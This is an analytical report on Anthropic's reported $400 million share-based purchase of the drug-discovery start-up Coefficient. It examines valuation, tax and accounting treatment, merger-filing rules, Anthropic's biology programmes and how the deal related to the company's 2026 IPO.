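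The deals compared here are unusual because their prices are public. Tunguz counted 5,700 acquisitions of AI and machine-learning companies from 2020 to 2025 and found a disclosed price for only 21% of them. The other 4,500 or so were mostly small teams joining larger companies without publicity. Accenture, the most frequent buyer, disclosed the price of three of its 21 purchases, and Apple disclosed two of its 17. Buyers are more likely to have to disclose large deals, and journalists are more likely to pursue them, so the typical price is almost certainly far below those that make the news. Coefficient's price might never have come out if Dimension had made only a small profit and had nothing to advertise to its investors.

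The press then reports the most extreme of the known figures and sometimes inflates them. TensorFeed's list of the highest reported pay packages includes Wang at $14.3 billion, but that is its figure for what Meta paid for a 49% stake in Scale, which is separate from Wang's pay at Meta.

A price per employee also doesn't reflect how long the employees stay. Google's deal with Character.AI brought the startup's co-founder Noam Shazeer back to Google. ifeng's *谷歌可能以超15亿美元价格收购AI编码代理公司Mechanize* (2026) reports that he had left for OpenAI by August 2026, two years after the deal.

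## What could make an eight-month-old company worth $400 million?

A company can be worth $400 million to one buyer and far less to everyone else. The sellers' minimum price is what they could get by staying independent or selling to someone else. The buyer's maximum is how much more the purchase would add to its business than its next best option, such as hiring a similar team. Any price between the two leaves both sides better off, and they settle on one by bargaining.

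Standard valuation methods estimate what a company is worth on its own, which is closer to the lowest price the sellers would accept. These methods require revenue, forecasts or a recent share price, and outsiders have almost none of this information for Coefficient.

### Why the usual methods give little guidance

Investors often value a growing company by multiplying its yearly revenue by a figure taken from similar companies. Anthropic's multiple was about 27 in February 2026, when it was valued at $380 billion and had run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of $14 billion, according to The Next Web. At that multiple, Coefficient would have needed about $14.7 million in yearly revenue to be worth $400 million, but it had no known revenue.

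A discounted cash flow calculation starts from forecasts instead. It adds up the cash a company should earn in each future year, after reducing later amounts to reflect the wait:

value today = sum of [expected cash in year t ÷ (1 + r)^t]

Here r is the yearly return that investors require. For a drug developer, the expected cash also depends on the chance that a drug reaches the market.

Coefficient had no known drug candidate, but a hypothetical one shows how much the valuation depends on what AI can do for drug development. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, said that AI could cut development from twelve years to seven or eight, and that better safety predictions could double the success rate from 8% to 16%, The Decoder reported. Suppose investors require a return of 12% a year, and ignore the cost of development. A drug with an 8% chance of approval in twelve years would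 have to be worth $19.5 billion on approval to justify paying $400 million now. With a 16% chance in eight years, it would have to be worth only $6.2 billion. If AI improves drug development as much as Narasimhan hopes, which is what an investor in Coefficient would have been betting on, the required value falls by two-thirds.

The last funding round's price is no more helpful. Coefficient announced no round, and the valuation of $7.5 million to $20 million inferred from Dimension's return was probably agreed with a single investor.

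Venture investors can value a company this young by working backwards from a future sale. An investor who wants 20 times their money back and thinks the company could sell for $8 billion would value it at $400 million today. That valuation depends almost entirely on the $8 billion guess. Prices of similar deals show what other buyers were willing to pay, but those buyers also had to guess what the companies would be worth later.

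### What Anthropic could have been paying for

The founders' scientific record is the only possible reason for the price that has strong public evidence. Frey has published more than 20 papers, according to The Next Web, and won the 2024 conference award. The newsletter Wyde credits the team's protein and antibody models with expression success rates of 97% to 100% in laboratory tests. Expression means that living cells produce the designed protein. Many computer-designed proteins fail at this step, so the result matters, but a protein that cells can produce may still be useless as a drug.

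The award-winning work also predates Coefficient. Other companies can read the papers and use the methods, so Anthropic didn't need to buy Coefficient for the methods. It needed the researchers only if they were likely to produce more work of that quality and few others could. Their record suggests they are likely to, but nobody has published evidence that few others could, such as a count of comparable researchers or an account of Anthropic failing to hire them.

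Buying the team may also have saved time. If Anthropic could have hired nine similar scientists for $3 million a year each, they would have cost $108 million over four years, $292 million less than the purchase price. If recruiting them would have taken a year, having the team a year earlier would need to be worth that $292 million. It could be, for a company whose revenue had grown more than tenfold a year for three years. But Coefficient's founders had assembled their team in about eight months without Anthropic's money or reputation, so Anthropic might have needed less than a year. The best argument for buying the team anyway is that Frey and Stanton had been at the same Genentech unit since 2022, and a newly hired group would not have had that shared experience.

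Software and models are harder to assess, because no outsider has described them in detail. Coefficient probably spent little on them. If Dimension paid $4 million to $10 million for its half, and that was most of the company's funding, Coefficient can't have spent much more than $10 million on salaries, computing and experiments. Anthropic paid 40 times that amount. A cheap model can still be valuable if it contains a new idea, but there is no public evidence of one.

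Anthropic may have wanted to keep the team away from a rival. Several rivals were active in the field, according to The Next Web. Google DeepMind had spun off Isomorphic Labs to design drugs with AI, Nvidia had agreed a five-year, $1 billion partnership with the drugmaker Eli Lilly, and OpenAI was working with Moderna on personalised cancer vaccines. OpenAI also bought a start-up called Orchestra Bio in October 2026. A competing offer would explain the price better than anything else, because it would directly raise the minimum the sellers would accept, but neither The Information nor Newcomer mentioned another bidder for Coefficient.

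Access to customers in the drug industry is the weakest explanation. Theologis probably had useful contacts from his earlier business roles, but BioSpace reported that Sanofi, Novo Nordisk and AbbVie used Claude before the deal. Genentech, the founders' former employer, is also a customer, and Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* quotes Genentech's head of research, Aviv Regev, on using Claude in laboratory work. Anthropic needed introductions less than it needed a product that these companies would pay more for. The Next Web argued that Coefficient's specialists could help build one.

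### The break-even test

Anthropic's shareholders gave up about 0.105% of the company to pay for Coefficient. They break even if the purchase raises Anthropic's expected value by the same percentage, which is about $400 million at the February valuation.

Expected value is an average weighted by probability, so the purchase could be worth $400 million even if it is unlikely to succeed. A 10% chance of adding $4 billion would be enough, and so would a 1% chance of adding $40 billion.

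The hurdle also looks low in terms of sales. If investors kept valuing Anthropic at 27 times its revenue, an extra $14.7 million in sales a year would add the $400 million price to its valuation. The research firm Sacra reports that more than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. Together they paid $26.1 billion, an average of about $2.2 million each. Seven more customers of that average size would be enough, if Anthropic would not have won them without the acquisition.

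The required gain of 0.105% is small because Anthropic is worth $380 billion, and the same calculation would make almost any small purchase look easy to justify. Anthropic could spend $400 million on each of a hundred start-ups and justify every purchase this way, but together they would cost $40 billion, more than a tenth of the company's value. A biotechnology company worth $4 billion would have to grow by 10% to recover the same $400 million.

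The test also can't be checked afterwards. Anthropic's pre-money valuation in its next funding round, in May 2026, was $900 billion, $520 billion more than its value after the February round. The gain needed to pay for Coefficient is less than 0.1% of that increase, too little to detect among everything else that happened to the company.

The most serious weakness of the break-even test is that it compares the purchase with doing nothing. Suppose the Coefficient team will add $1 billion to Anthropic's value. The purchase passes the test because Anthropic gains $600 million after paying the price. But if the owners would have accepted $150 million, Anthropic still overpaid by $250 million. And if it could have hired a different team for $100 million that would add $900 million, it would have been $200 million better off doing that.

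To show that $400 million was a good price, Anthropic would need evidence about the alternatives, such as a rival's offer, a lower bid that the owners rejected or a failed attempt to recruit similar scientists, but no such evidence is public.

### Criticism of the price, and the replies

The Next Web expected scepticism about paying this much for a team without revenue. Its own doubts were mostly about AI in general, and it asked whether the leading models could produce real scientific breakthroughs or would remain very expensive assistants for reviewing the literature.

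Kauderer-Abrams, who runs the group that the Coefficient staff joined, was also cautious, telling Tech Brew (2025) in November 2025 that it was too early to judge whether AI had sped up drug discovery because the first AI-designed drugs were only entering early clinical trials. If he couldn't yet tell, a buyer five months later had little basis for a precise price.

TechInformed described the deal as adding a more specialised research team to a programme that Anthropic had already set up. This makes the purchase less of a gamble, since the team could improve products that already had users. Anthropic's existing programme explains its interest in protein designers but doesn't account for the $400 million price.

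Catenaa, a small news site, argued that the deal was financially immaterial because the dilution was only 0.1%. This is the break-even test again and has the same faults. Catenaa's other points are better. It saw the main risk as the team leaving or working badly inside a much larger company, and it proposed judging the deal by how many contracts Anthropic signs with drug companies.

Contracts can be counted, but Anthropic might have won them without Coefficient. *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development* (Jensen, 2026) reported that Novo Nordisk agreed in September 2026 to use Claude Science, Anthropic's software for researchers. But Novo was already using Claude before Anthropic bought Coefficient. Sacra's profile, updated in November, found that Anthropic did not yet have a separately disclosed, commercially significant source of revenue from scientific research.

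The Next Web also defended the price, suggesting that it reflected what Anthropic believed it could build with the right researchers more than what Coefficient had already built. That is probably true, but it doesn't explain why the price was $400 million rather than $100 million or $1 billion.

### Anthropic's biology work before and after the deal

Anthropic had broad ambitions in biology before it bought Coefficient. When it launched Claude for Life Sciences in October 2025, Anthropic said it wanted Claude to support the whole research process, from early discovery to selling a finished product. In February 2026 it announced partnerships with the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, two large research non-profits. Fortune (2026) reported that both were using Claude-based AI agents to reduce delays in analysing and annotating data.

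Anthropic moved closer to making drugs itself after the deal. In June 2026 it launched Claude Science and said it would research treatments for diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable, concentrating on the stages before human trials. This could cause trouble with customers. EMARKETER warned in *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* that drugmakers might come to see Anthropic as a competitor, but thought it was too early for firm conclusions.

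#### The Bay Area laboratory

In September, Kauderer-Abrams confirmed that Anthropic had a wet lab, a laboratory for physical experiments, in the San Francisco Bay Area (Reuters, *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program*, 2026). A spokesperson said the lab was "not for drug discovery specifically" and that Anthropic was not competing with drug companies (Deutscher, *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*, 2026). Anthropic plans to have Claude control robots there for some tasks. For now, human scientists do all the lab work, according to an Anthropic post quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026).

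Anthropic announced the laboratory's first discovery on 23 September. About 950 Claude agents had searched biological data for 21 hours and helped find an enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic compared its layout to CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Nobody yet knows what the new system does. A biologist in Copenhagen said his team had already been studying the same enzymes for four years. General news outlets covered the dispute, for example in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026). Anthropic nevertheless described the find to investors in its October prospectus as a molecular machine that might have uses in gene editing. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes the passage.

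#### Mithril Medicine

In July 2026 Anthropic bought Mithril Medicine, a drug developer whose only full-time employee was its founder, Cody Tranbarger. Anthropic didn't announce the purchase until late October and didn't disclose the price, according to 凤凰网's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026). Mithril had part-time scientific advisers and money from the venture firm Atlas Venture. It paid 11 outside laboratories to run its experiments, and Tranbarger used Claude to manage contracts, schedules and data.

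Mithril was developing treatments for two rare inherited muscle diseases in which cells lose their attachment to the surrounding tissue. Its approach is to reconnect them with an antibody that binds to the cell at one end and the tissue at the other. It took one candidate from idea to mouse experiments in less than 18 months. Mice on the highest dose had about twice the grip strength of untreated mice. Four of the eight untreated mice died during the experiment, compared with one on the highest dose. If the highest-dose group also had eight mice, chance alone would produce a survival advantage at least this large about one time in seven, so the strength results are more encouraging. Human trials could start no earlier than late 2028.

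#### Results from partners

Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) announced the drug programmes from the Mithril purchase and work with six outside organisations. *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药*, by 龙 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the results in detail.

Three of the partners used Claude to design or improve molecules:

- Generate Biomedicines works on CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. Its scientists used Claude to redesign part of the genetic instructions. One design was about 70% shorter than the standard version, and cells carrying it made roughly ten times as many of the receptors that recognise a tumour.
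- Divergence Labs is developing a food-allergy drug that removes IgE, the antibody behind allergic reactions, from immune cells. Claude produced about 35,000 designs in a month with little human help. Early screening found 20 that could strip IgE from cells, and three of those worked better than the standard drug.
- BigHat Biosciences tested about 1,010 variants of its drug candidates in ten weeks, changing its measurements and experiments partway through after Claude helped to reanalyse the data. The best variant bound its target more than ten times as strongly as before.

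The other three used Claude for documents and planning. Enveda had it check 1,061 pages of manufacturing records, and it found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and seven they had missed. *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (Udinmwen, 2026) leads with the drop in human review time, from more than 25 hours to less than three. Bristol Myers Squibb used Claude to plan clinical trials and estimate their chances of success, and the investment firm The Column Group used it to assess which biological targets were worth pursuing.

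These results weaken The Next Web's suspicion that AI would be limited to reviewing literature. Most of the projects have not reached human trials, so they can't yet show whether Claude makes drugs more likely to succeed.

### How much of this came from Coefficient's team?

Only two later developments have a documented link to the purchase. The staff joined Anthropic's life sciences group, and Anthropic listed the purchase in its prospectus among its investments in expertise. No published account shows that the deal caused the other developments.

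The laboratory is the closest match in time, because Anthropic's biology research group formed in spring 2026, just when the Coefficient staff arrived. But Coefficient was based in New York, the laboratory is in California, and Frey and Stanton are computational scientists. Anthropic may also have planned the laboratory before it bought the company. The enzyme discovery came from searching existing viral DNA rather than designing new proteins.

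Anthropic's first in-house drug programmes came from Mithril, and Tranbarger joined to continue running them. The Coefficient team may have helped evaluate Mithril or improve its antibodies, but neither 凤凰网 nor 龙 mentions the team.

The partner projects look more like Coefficient's work. Designing antibodies and choosing the next round of experiments are close to what Frey and Stanton did at Genentech. The Information's description of the platform also includes trial planning and regulatory documents. The resemblance is weak evidence, because any company selling AI to drug developers would work on the same tasks, and Anthropic already offered tools for several of them before April. The partners' own scientists also did much of the work, and Anthropic released more capable versions of Claude during those months.

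The team's influence on protein design would matter most to the price. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude can design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, at least as well as leading human experts. Deutscher describes a separate test in which Claude Mythos 5.1 proposed 12 binders and six worked, a success rate of 50% compared with the usual 10% to 15%. Even at a 15% success rate, six or more of the 12 would work by chance in only about one in 200 such tests.

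The Coefficient team may already have been worth far more than $400 million to Anthropic if they helped Claude reach that level. But if Claude got there through general improvements, Anthropic paid a very high price for protein-design experts a few months before its own model could do much of their work.

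## Why pay in shares instead of cash?

Anthropic could easily have bought Coefficient with cash. It had raised $30 billion in February 2026, less than two months before news of the deal broke, and $400 million is 1.3% of that. The more likely reason for paying in shares is that they benefited the sellers, who could profit from Anthropic's later growth and, if the deal met certain conditions, put off a tax bill of around 40%. Shares also gave Anthropic a team with a personal stake in its success.

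Neither company has explained why the payment was in shares. The share price, share class and tax treatment are also unknown, so any explanation has to rely on the general rules for such deals.

### From a dollar price to a number of shares

Buyer and seller in a share deal usually agree on a dollar price first. They divide it by an agreed price per share, and the buyer issues that many new shares:

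new shares = purchase price ÷ agreed price per share

Suppose a buyer has one million shares, and investors paid $100 a share in its last funding round. The buyer agrees to acquire a start-up for $1 million in shares. At $100 a share, it issues 10,000 new shares to the sellers, who then own 0.99% of the enlarged company.

But those investors paid $100 for preferred shares, which carry extra protections. Sellers often receive common shares, the kind founders and employees hold, and the two sides may agree that a common share is worth only $80. For the same $1 million price, the sellers then receive 12,500 shares, or 1.23% of the company, which is a quarter more shares than they would get at $100 each. If the company later lists, preferred shares normally convert into common ones, and each of the sellers' shares is then worth as much as one of the investors'.

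With the same 20% discount, $400 million would have bought about 0.13% of Anthropic instead of 0.105%. A stake of 0.105% is worth $400 million at the February price for preferred shares, but only $320 million if common shares are worth 20% less. Dimension could have used either figure in its letter to describe the same shares.

The protections on Anthropic's preferred shares justify only a small discount on its common shares. If someone had bought Anthropic for $285 billion, three-quarters of its February valuation, the February investors' right to get their money back first would have given them $30 billion instead of a proportional $22.5 billion, leaving the other shareholders with about 3% less. Appraisers often discount common shares further because they are hard to sell, but a private company's preferred shares are hard to sell too.

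Anthropic's October registration statement describes two classes of common stock with economic rights: Class A shares, which have one vote each, and Class N shares, which have no vote except where the law requires one and belong mainly to strategic business partners. Coefficient's owners probably received voting shares, since they were not partners of that kind, but the classes may have been different in April. Anthropic sold Class A shares at $83 each in its November public offering (Anthropic, 2026), but the April share price can't be inferred from that, because the company's value had changed since then and companies often split their shares before listing.

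### What the payment cost existing shareholders

Anthropic could have raised $400 million by selling new shares to investors and paid Coefficient's owners in cash. At the same share price, it would have issued the same number of shares and diluted existing holders by the same 0.105%. The only difference is that the investors, rather than Coefficient's owners, would have owned the new shares.

Paying from cash that Anthropic already held creates no new shares, so existing holders keep their full percentage of a company with $400 million less in the bank. If the share price is fair, paying in cash and paying in shares cost them the same on the day of the deal, but the costs differ once Anthropic's value changes.

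| Anthropic's value after the deal | Cost of giving new shares to the sellers | Cost of selling new shares and paying in cash | Cost of paying from existing cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by half | $200 million | $200 million | $400 million |
| Stays the same | $400 million | $400 million | $400 million |
| Doubles | $800 million | $800 million | $400 million |

The table leaves out any interest the cash would have earned. Paying in shares costs more than paying in cash if the buyer's value rises, and less if it falls. Managers who expect rapid growth should therefore prefer to pay in cash. Anthropic's managers had good reason to expect it after three years of more than tenfold revenue growth, and the company's value more than doubled by the May funding round.

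Anthropic was not short of cash. Citing the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion in October. Those figures include money raised in May, so they overstate what it had in April. Mowshowitz also put its commitments to pay for computing at roughly $800 billion and expected it to need more. Anthropic may want to keep all the cash it can to meet those commitments, but $400 million is only 0.05% of them.

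Those commitments weaken the case for cash a little. If Anthropic had spent $400 million in cash on Coefficient, it might have had to replace the money later by selling shares. That would have diluted existing shareholders anyway, but at the later share price. Waiting would still have been better for them if the price had risen, since at twice the price Anthropic would have needed to sell only half as many shares, but worse if the price had fallen.

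The table also leaves out the possibility that the sellers might have wanted more than $400 million if Anthropic had paid in cash. Someone who expects Anthropic's shares to rise by half should value $400 million in shares at about $600 million in cash, before allowing for risk. If the cash price was $600 million, paying $400 million in shares was cheaper for existing shareholders unless Anthropic's value rose by more than half. Nobody has reported a cash offer, so outsiders can't tell whether the sellers gave up anything to get shares.

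### What the sellers gained and risked

The obvious attraction of shares was that they might rise in value. They let Coefficient's founders keep a financial stake in AI through a company that, unlike Coefficient, had revenue and customers. If the founders had taken cash, their only stake in Anthropic would have been any shares granted as pay.

However, being paid in shares would leave most of the founder's wealth in one company, which would also pay their salary. Dimension's fund had a similar concentration of risk.

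The sellers also could not count on turning the shares into cash soon, because in April 2026 Anthropic was private and its listing was only a possibility. Shareholders of a private company sometimes sell to other investors, but the company's rules commonly require its consent or give it the first chance to buy. Many large start-ups arrange occasional share sales for their staff, who usually have little choice over the timing or the price.

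Federal securities law also restricts resale to the public of shares that aren't registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A company can issue unregistered shares to a small group of people, which suits the purchase of a start-up with few owners. Under the SEC's Rule 144, the usual route for resale, holders must wait one year if the company doesn't file public reports, or six months once it has been subject to public reporting for at least 90 days. Executives, directors and others with control over the company also face limits on how much they can sell at a time.

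If Anthropic issued the shares in early April 2026, the one-year wait would end in April 2027. Anthropic's November listing started the 90-day period, so most of Coefficient's former owners could sell under the six-month rule from about mid-February 2027. A lock-up agreement could delay their sales further.

Payment in shares also makes vesting more effective. Anthropic could have paid each employee $5 million a year in cash for four years on condition that they stayed. If it instead promised each of them shares worth $5 million a year, and the shares doubled in value, anyone who left would give up $10 million a year. The incentive to stay strengthens as the company succeeds, which is when rivals are most likely to approach its staff, and weakens if the shares fall.

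### How a share exchange can defer tax

US tax law normally treats an exchange of one company's shares for another's as a sale, so sellers owe tax on the gain even if they receive no cash. Under that rule, Coefficient's founders would have owed tax in cash on shares they couldn't sell.

The hypothetical founder who received $45 million and had paid almost nothing for the original shares would have had a short-term gain, because Coefficient was only about eight months old. The top federal rate on such gains is 37%, plus a 3.8% tax on investment income, so the founder would have owed about $18.4 million before state and city taxes.

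Payment in shares can let the seller's shareholders defer tax. Under sections 354 and 368 of the Internal Revenue Code, the federal tax law, shareholders who receive only the buyer's shares owe no tax at the time if the acquisition qualifies as a reorganisation. They pay tax when they sell the new shares, and their gain is measured from what they paid for the old ones, known as their basis. If the share price falls before they sell, the tax falls too.

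The rules set several conditions:

- Enough of the payment must be in the buyer's shares. About 40% is sufficient in a straightforward merger. In the common structure where the start-up survives as a subsidiary, its owners must exchange at least 80% of it for voting shares.
- The buyer must continue the start-up's business or use a significant part of its assets.
- The deal must have a business purpose beyond saving tax.

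An acquihire can have trouble meeting the second condition, because the buyer often drops the start-up's product and puts the engineers to work on something else. Coefficient's team joined a group that also applies AI to biology, so Anthropic could argue that it had continued the same line of business. An all-share payment would easily meet the first condition if the shares carried votes. The deal therefore looks like it could qualify, but nobody has published its legal structure.

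A qualifying exchange can reduce the tax as well as delay it. The time a founder held Coefficient's shares counts towards the holding period of the Anthropic shares. Someone who bought Coefficient shares in August 2025 would have held them for a year by August 2026. After that, the top federal rate falls to 23.8%, including the tax on investment income. The tax on a $45 million gain would be about $10.7 million, $7.7 million less than in a cash sale in April.

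This advantage was probably worth more to the founders than to many of Dimension's investors, because pension funds and university endowments supply a large part of venture capital money and mostly pay no US tax on such gains. The advantage also doesn't cover shares that Anthropic granted to the staff as new pay, which are usually taxable as wages when they vest.

### The small-business stock exclusion

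A second tax rule, Section 1202 of the tax code, lets individuals who hold qualifying shares in a small company for several years exclude some or all of their gain from taxable income. They must have acquired the shares directly from the company when its assets did not exceed a set limit.

Congress made the rule more generous in July 2025, just before Coefficient's founding. The old version required shareholders to hold their shares for more than five years. For shares acquired after the change, the minimum is three years, according to the current text reproduced in Bradford Tax Institute's *Internal Revenue Code Section 1202(h)*. Shareholders can exclude half the gain then, three-quarters after four years and all of it after five. The company's assets can't exceed $75 million when it issues the shares.

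The law also caps the exclusion for each shareholder. The older cap is $10 million or ten times the shareholder's basis, whichever is larger (Lee, Comeau and colleagues, 2020). Congress raised the dollar figure to $15 million for newer shares.

After eight months, Coefficient's owners were still more than two years short of the minimum holding period, so none of them could have used the exclusion if Anthropic had paid cash. Under Section 1045, those who had held their shares for more than six months could have deferred the tax by putting the proceeds into another qualifying small company within 60 days, but that is little help to someone who wants to keep the money.

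A qualifying share exchange keeps the exclusion available. Anthropic is too large for its own shares to count as small-business stock, but under section 1202(h)(4) the shares received in the exchange take on the status of the shares they replace. The holding period continues from the original purchase, so shares bought in August 2025 would reach three years in August 2028 and five in August 2030. The exclusion covers only the gain that existed on the day of the exchange, and any later rise in Anthropic's shares is taxed normally.

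The $15 million cap would apply to the founder with $45 million, who would save about $3.6 million in federal tax by selling after August 2030. An early employee with 1% of Coefficient, worth $4 million at the sale, could exclude all of that and save about $950,000. Both would have to hold the shares for years to get the full benefit, and the shares could fall by more than the tax saved.

Coefficient might also fail to qualify because Section 1202 excludes businesses whose principal asset is the reputation or skill of one or more employees. If Anthropic paid $400 million mainly for the team, the tax authorities could argue that the team was Coefficient's principal asset. But they have interpreted almost identical wording in another tax rule narrowly, applying it to things like celebrity endorsements, and Coefficient could point to its models and software as assets. Even so, the founders would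 have a stronger case if Anthropic had bought technology as well as people.

### How the purchase appears in the accounts

When one business buys another, American accounting rules require the buyer to record the identifiable assets at their estimated value. These could include software, patents and unfinished research. The buyer records the rest of the price as goodwill.

Accounting rules count the value of an acquired team as part of goodwill rather than as a separate asset, because the buyer doesn't own its employees. Most of the price of an acquihire can therefore be recorded as goodwill, even if the buyer knows exactly whom it wanted and why.

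Shares that employees lose if they leave count as pay, not as part of the purchase price, and the buyer records their cost as the staff earn them. Suppose $100 million of the $400 million depended on the staff staying for four years, and Coefficient had $5 million in cash and $50 million of software and research. Anthropic would then record a purchase price of $300 million, of which $245 million would be goodwill. It would record the other $100 million as an expense of $25 million a year.

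The distinction affects reported profit. Goodwill stays on a listed company's balance sheet unless its value falls, whereas pay reduces profit as the staff earn it. The effect would be tiny for Anthropic, because the expense in this example is $6.25 million a quarter and Mowshowitz gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion.

Paying in shares complicates the accounts in a way that paying cash does not, because the shares must be recorded at their fair value on the day the purchase closes, whatever price the two sides agreed. If Anthropic used February's share price but its shares were worth 25% more by April, $400 million of shares would appear in the accounts at $500 million. The price investors paid in May makes such a rise realistic. SEC staff often question companies that put a low value on shares issued in the months before a listing.

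This assumes that Coefficient counted as a business under the accounting rules. A start-up without revenue can qualify if it has a skilled, organised workforce and something for that workforce to develop, such as unfinished technology. Coefficient probably met that test. If it didn't, Anthropic would treat the deal as a purchase of assets, and would record the workforce as an asset and no goodwill.

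### Did the deal need a merger filing?

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires the parties to certain acquisitions to notify the US antitrust authorities and wait, usually for 30 days, before closing. Paying in shares doesn't avoid this requirement, because the thresholds depend on the value of the deal and the size of the parties.

The thresholds in the Federal Trade Commission's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) took effect on 17 February 2026. Deals worth $133.9 million or less need no filing, and deals above $535.5 million generally need one regardless of the parties' size. Coefficient's $400 million price falls between the two, and would still do so if half of it counted as pay and were excluded.

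In that middle range, a filing is necessary only if both parties are large enough. Anthropic easily exceeded the larger threshold of $267.8 million in sales or assets. For a target that isn't a manufacturer and has little revenue, the 2026 threshold is $26.8 million in total assets (U.S. Code, 2017). If Dimension had invested $4 million to $10 million and Coefficient had little other funding, Coefficient's own assets were well below that.

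But the test measures each party's ultimate parent and everything the parent controls, not just the start-up, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Trade Commission Announces 2026 HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees*. Under a Federal Trade Commission rule, someone controls a company if they hold 50% or more of its voting shares or have a contractual right to choose at least half of its directors.

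Whether the deal required a filing may therefore depend on what "half-owned" means. If one Dimension fund held exactly 50% of Coefficient's votes, that fund was its parent. A $500 million fund would almost certainly have had more than $26.8 million in assets, so Anthropic and Dimension would have had to file unless an exemption applied. If the fund held 49.9% and could not choose half the board, Coefficient would normally have been its own parent and probably too small to require a filing. Two separate Dimension funds with a quarter each might also have lacked control. Press reports describe the stake as about half, which isn't precise enough to show which case applies.

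The payment in shares also raised the question of whether Dimension had to file, because it was acquiring part of Anthropic. Its roughly $200 million in shares was above the $133.9 million threshold. The law exempts holdings of up to 10% if the owner does not intend to take part in the company's basic business decisions. Dimension's stake was about 0.05%, so it could probably use that exemption. If the shares were non-voting, it would not have needed one.

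Merger filings are confidential, but the authorities publish a list of deals they allow to close before the waiting period ends. The Federal Trade Commission's *Granting of Requests for Early Termination of the Waiting Period* (2026), which covers March, doesn't include Anthropic or Coefficient, and neither does the commission's list for February. Those are the most relevant months if the deal had closed by early April, as TechCrunch's sources said, although BioSpace reported that the closing date was unclear.

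Their absence from the early termination lists is weak evidence that they didn't file. Dechert's *DAMITT Q1 2026* found that the authorities granted early termination in only 24% of the deals reported between March 2025 and March 2026. If a filing seemed 50% likely before checking the lists, their absence lowers that to about 43%.

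## How did the deal relate to Anthropic's IPO?

Anthropic was reportedly in early talks with banks about an IPO when it bought Coefficient. By the time it went public in November 2026, the shares it had paid with were probably worth more than three times their February price. The prospect of an IPO may have made the sellers more willing to accept shares, but there is no public evidence that Anthropic bought the company because of it.

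### From the spring reports to the listing

The spring's first reports of a possible listing appeared on 26 March 2026, a week before news of the Coefficient deal. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Considers Fourth-Quarter IPO*, The Information reported that Anthropic's executives were considering going public as early as the fourth quarter and that some bankers expected the company to raise more than $60 billion. That evening, Bloomberg's *Claude AI Maker Anthropic Considers IPO as Soon as October* (2026) gave October as the earliest month.

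Both outlets relied on unnamed sources. Bloomberg's described early discussions with Wall Street banks about leading roles in the IPO, and some expected Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley to be under consideration. Anthropic had apparently not chosen its banks yet. The sources thought October was the earliest Anthropic could list, which doesn't mean it planned to list then.

On 28 May Anthropic raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) noted that this valued Anthropic above OpenAI for the first time. On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a draft Form S-1 confidentially, so that SEC staff could review it before the public saw it. The company said this gave it "the option to go public" and that the offering would depend on market conditions, so two months after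 the Coefficient reports it had still not committed to a listing.

The timetable then slipped. Quartz (2026) reported that October was still the target in July and that OpenAI had put off its listing until 2027. According to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*, The Information reported in late August that Anthropic would publish its prospectus after Labor Day, 7 September, and might list in late September or early October. Anthropic didn't publish the filing until 26 October, when it said it had not decided the price or the number of shares (Anthropic, 2026).

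SEC rules require at least 15 days between publishing such a filing and starting formal presentations to investors. On 10 November, 15 days after publishing its filing, Anthropic proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still gave that range on 17 November. The next day Anthropic set the price at $83 and enlarged the offering to 980 million shares (Anthropic, 2026).

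Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The banks running the sale used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which took the offering to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of that, and selling shareholders received the rest. Anthropic announced that seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had bought a further $26.0 billion of Class N shares at the same price.

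The spring reports proved largely accurate. Anthropic listed in the quarter The Information had named, 19 days after the end of the earliest month Bloomberg had given, and raised about twice what the bankers had expected. But Coefficient's owners took their shares while the talks were still at an early stage, and the listing could easily have come later. Investors were questioning the schedule as late as November, when AI shares were falling, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026).

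### Did the prospect of a listing drive the deal?

JBizNews reported that Anthropic had bought Coefficient "as" it was considering an IPO as early as October. That wording suggests a connection between the purchase and the IPO, but the only support for it is the timing.

The timing is weak evidence of a link between the deal and the IPO. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, Vercept in February 2026, Coefficient by early April and Mithril in July, or roughly one company every two months. At that rate, news of a purchase had about a one in five chance of falling within a week of any given date. The IPO was also in the news repeatedly from March to November, so almost any purchase that year would have been close in time to a report about the IPO.

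An expected listing could have made the sellers willing to accept less Anthropic stock. People usually value shares they can't sell below shares they can, and an expected listing shortens the wait. Suppose Coefficient's owners would have accepted $300 million in cash. If they valued unlisted Anthropic shares at 25% below face value, they would have needed $400 million of them. If an expected listing reduced that discount to 10%, $333 million would have been enough, and Anthropic would have saved $67 million.

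Dimension had a particular reason to care when Anthropic might go public. Venture funds typically have about ten years to return money to their investors, which they do by selling their holdings or handing over listed shares. Someone at Dimension probably asked about the timing.

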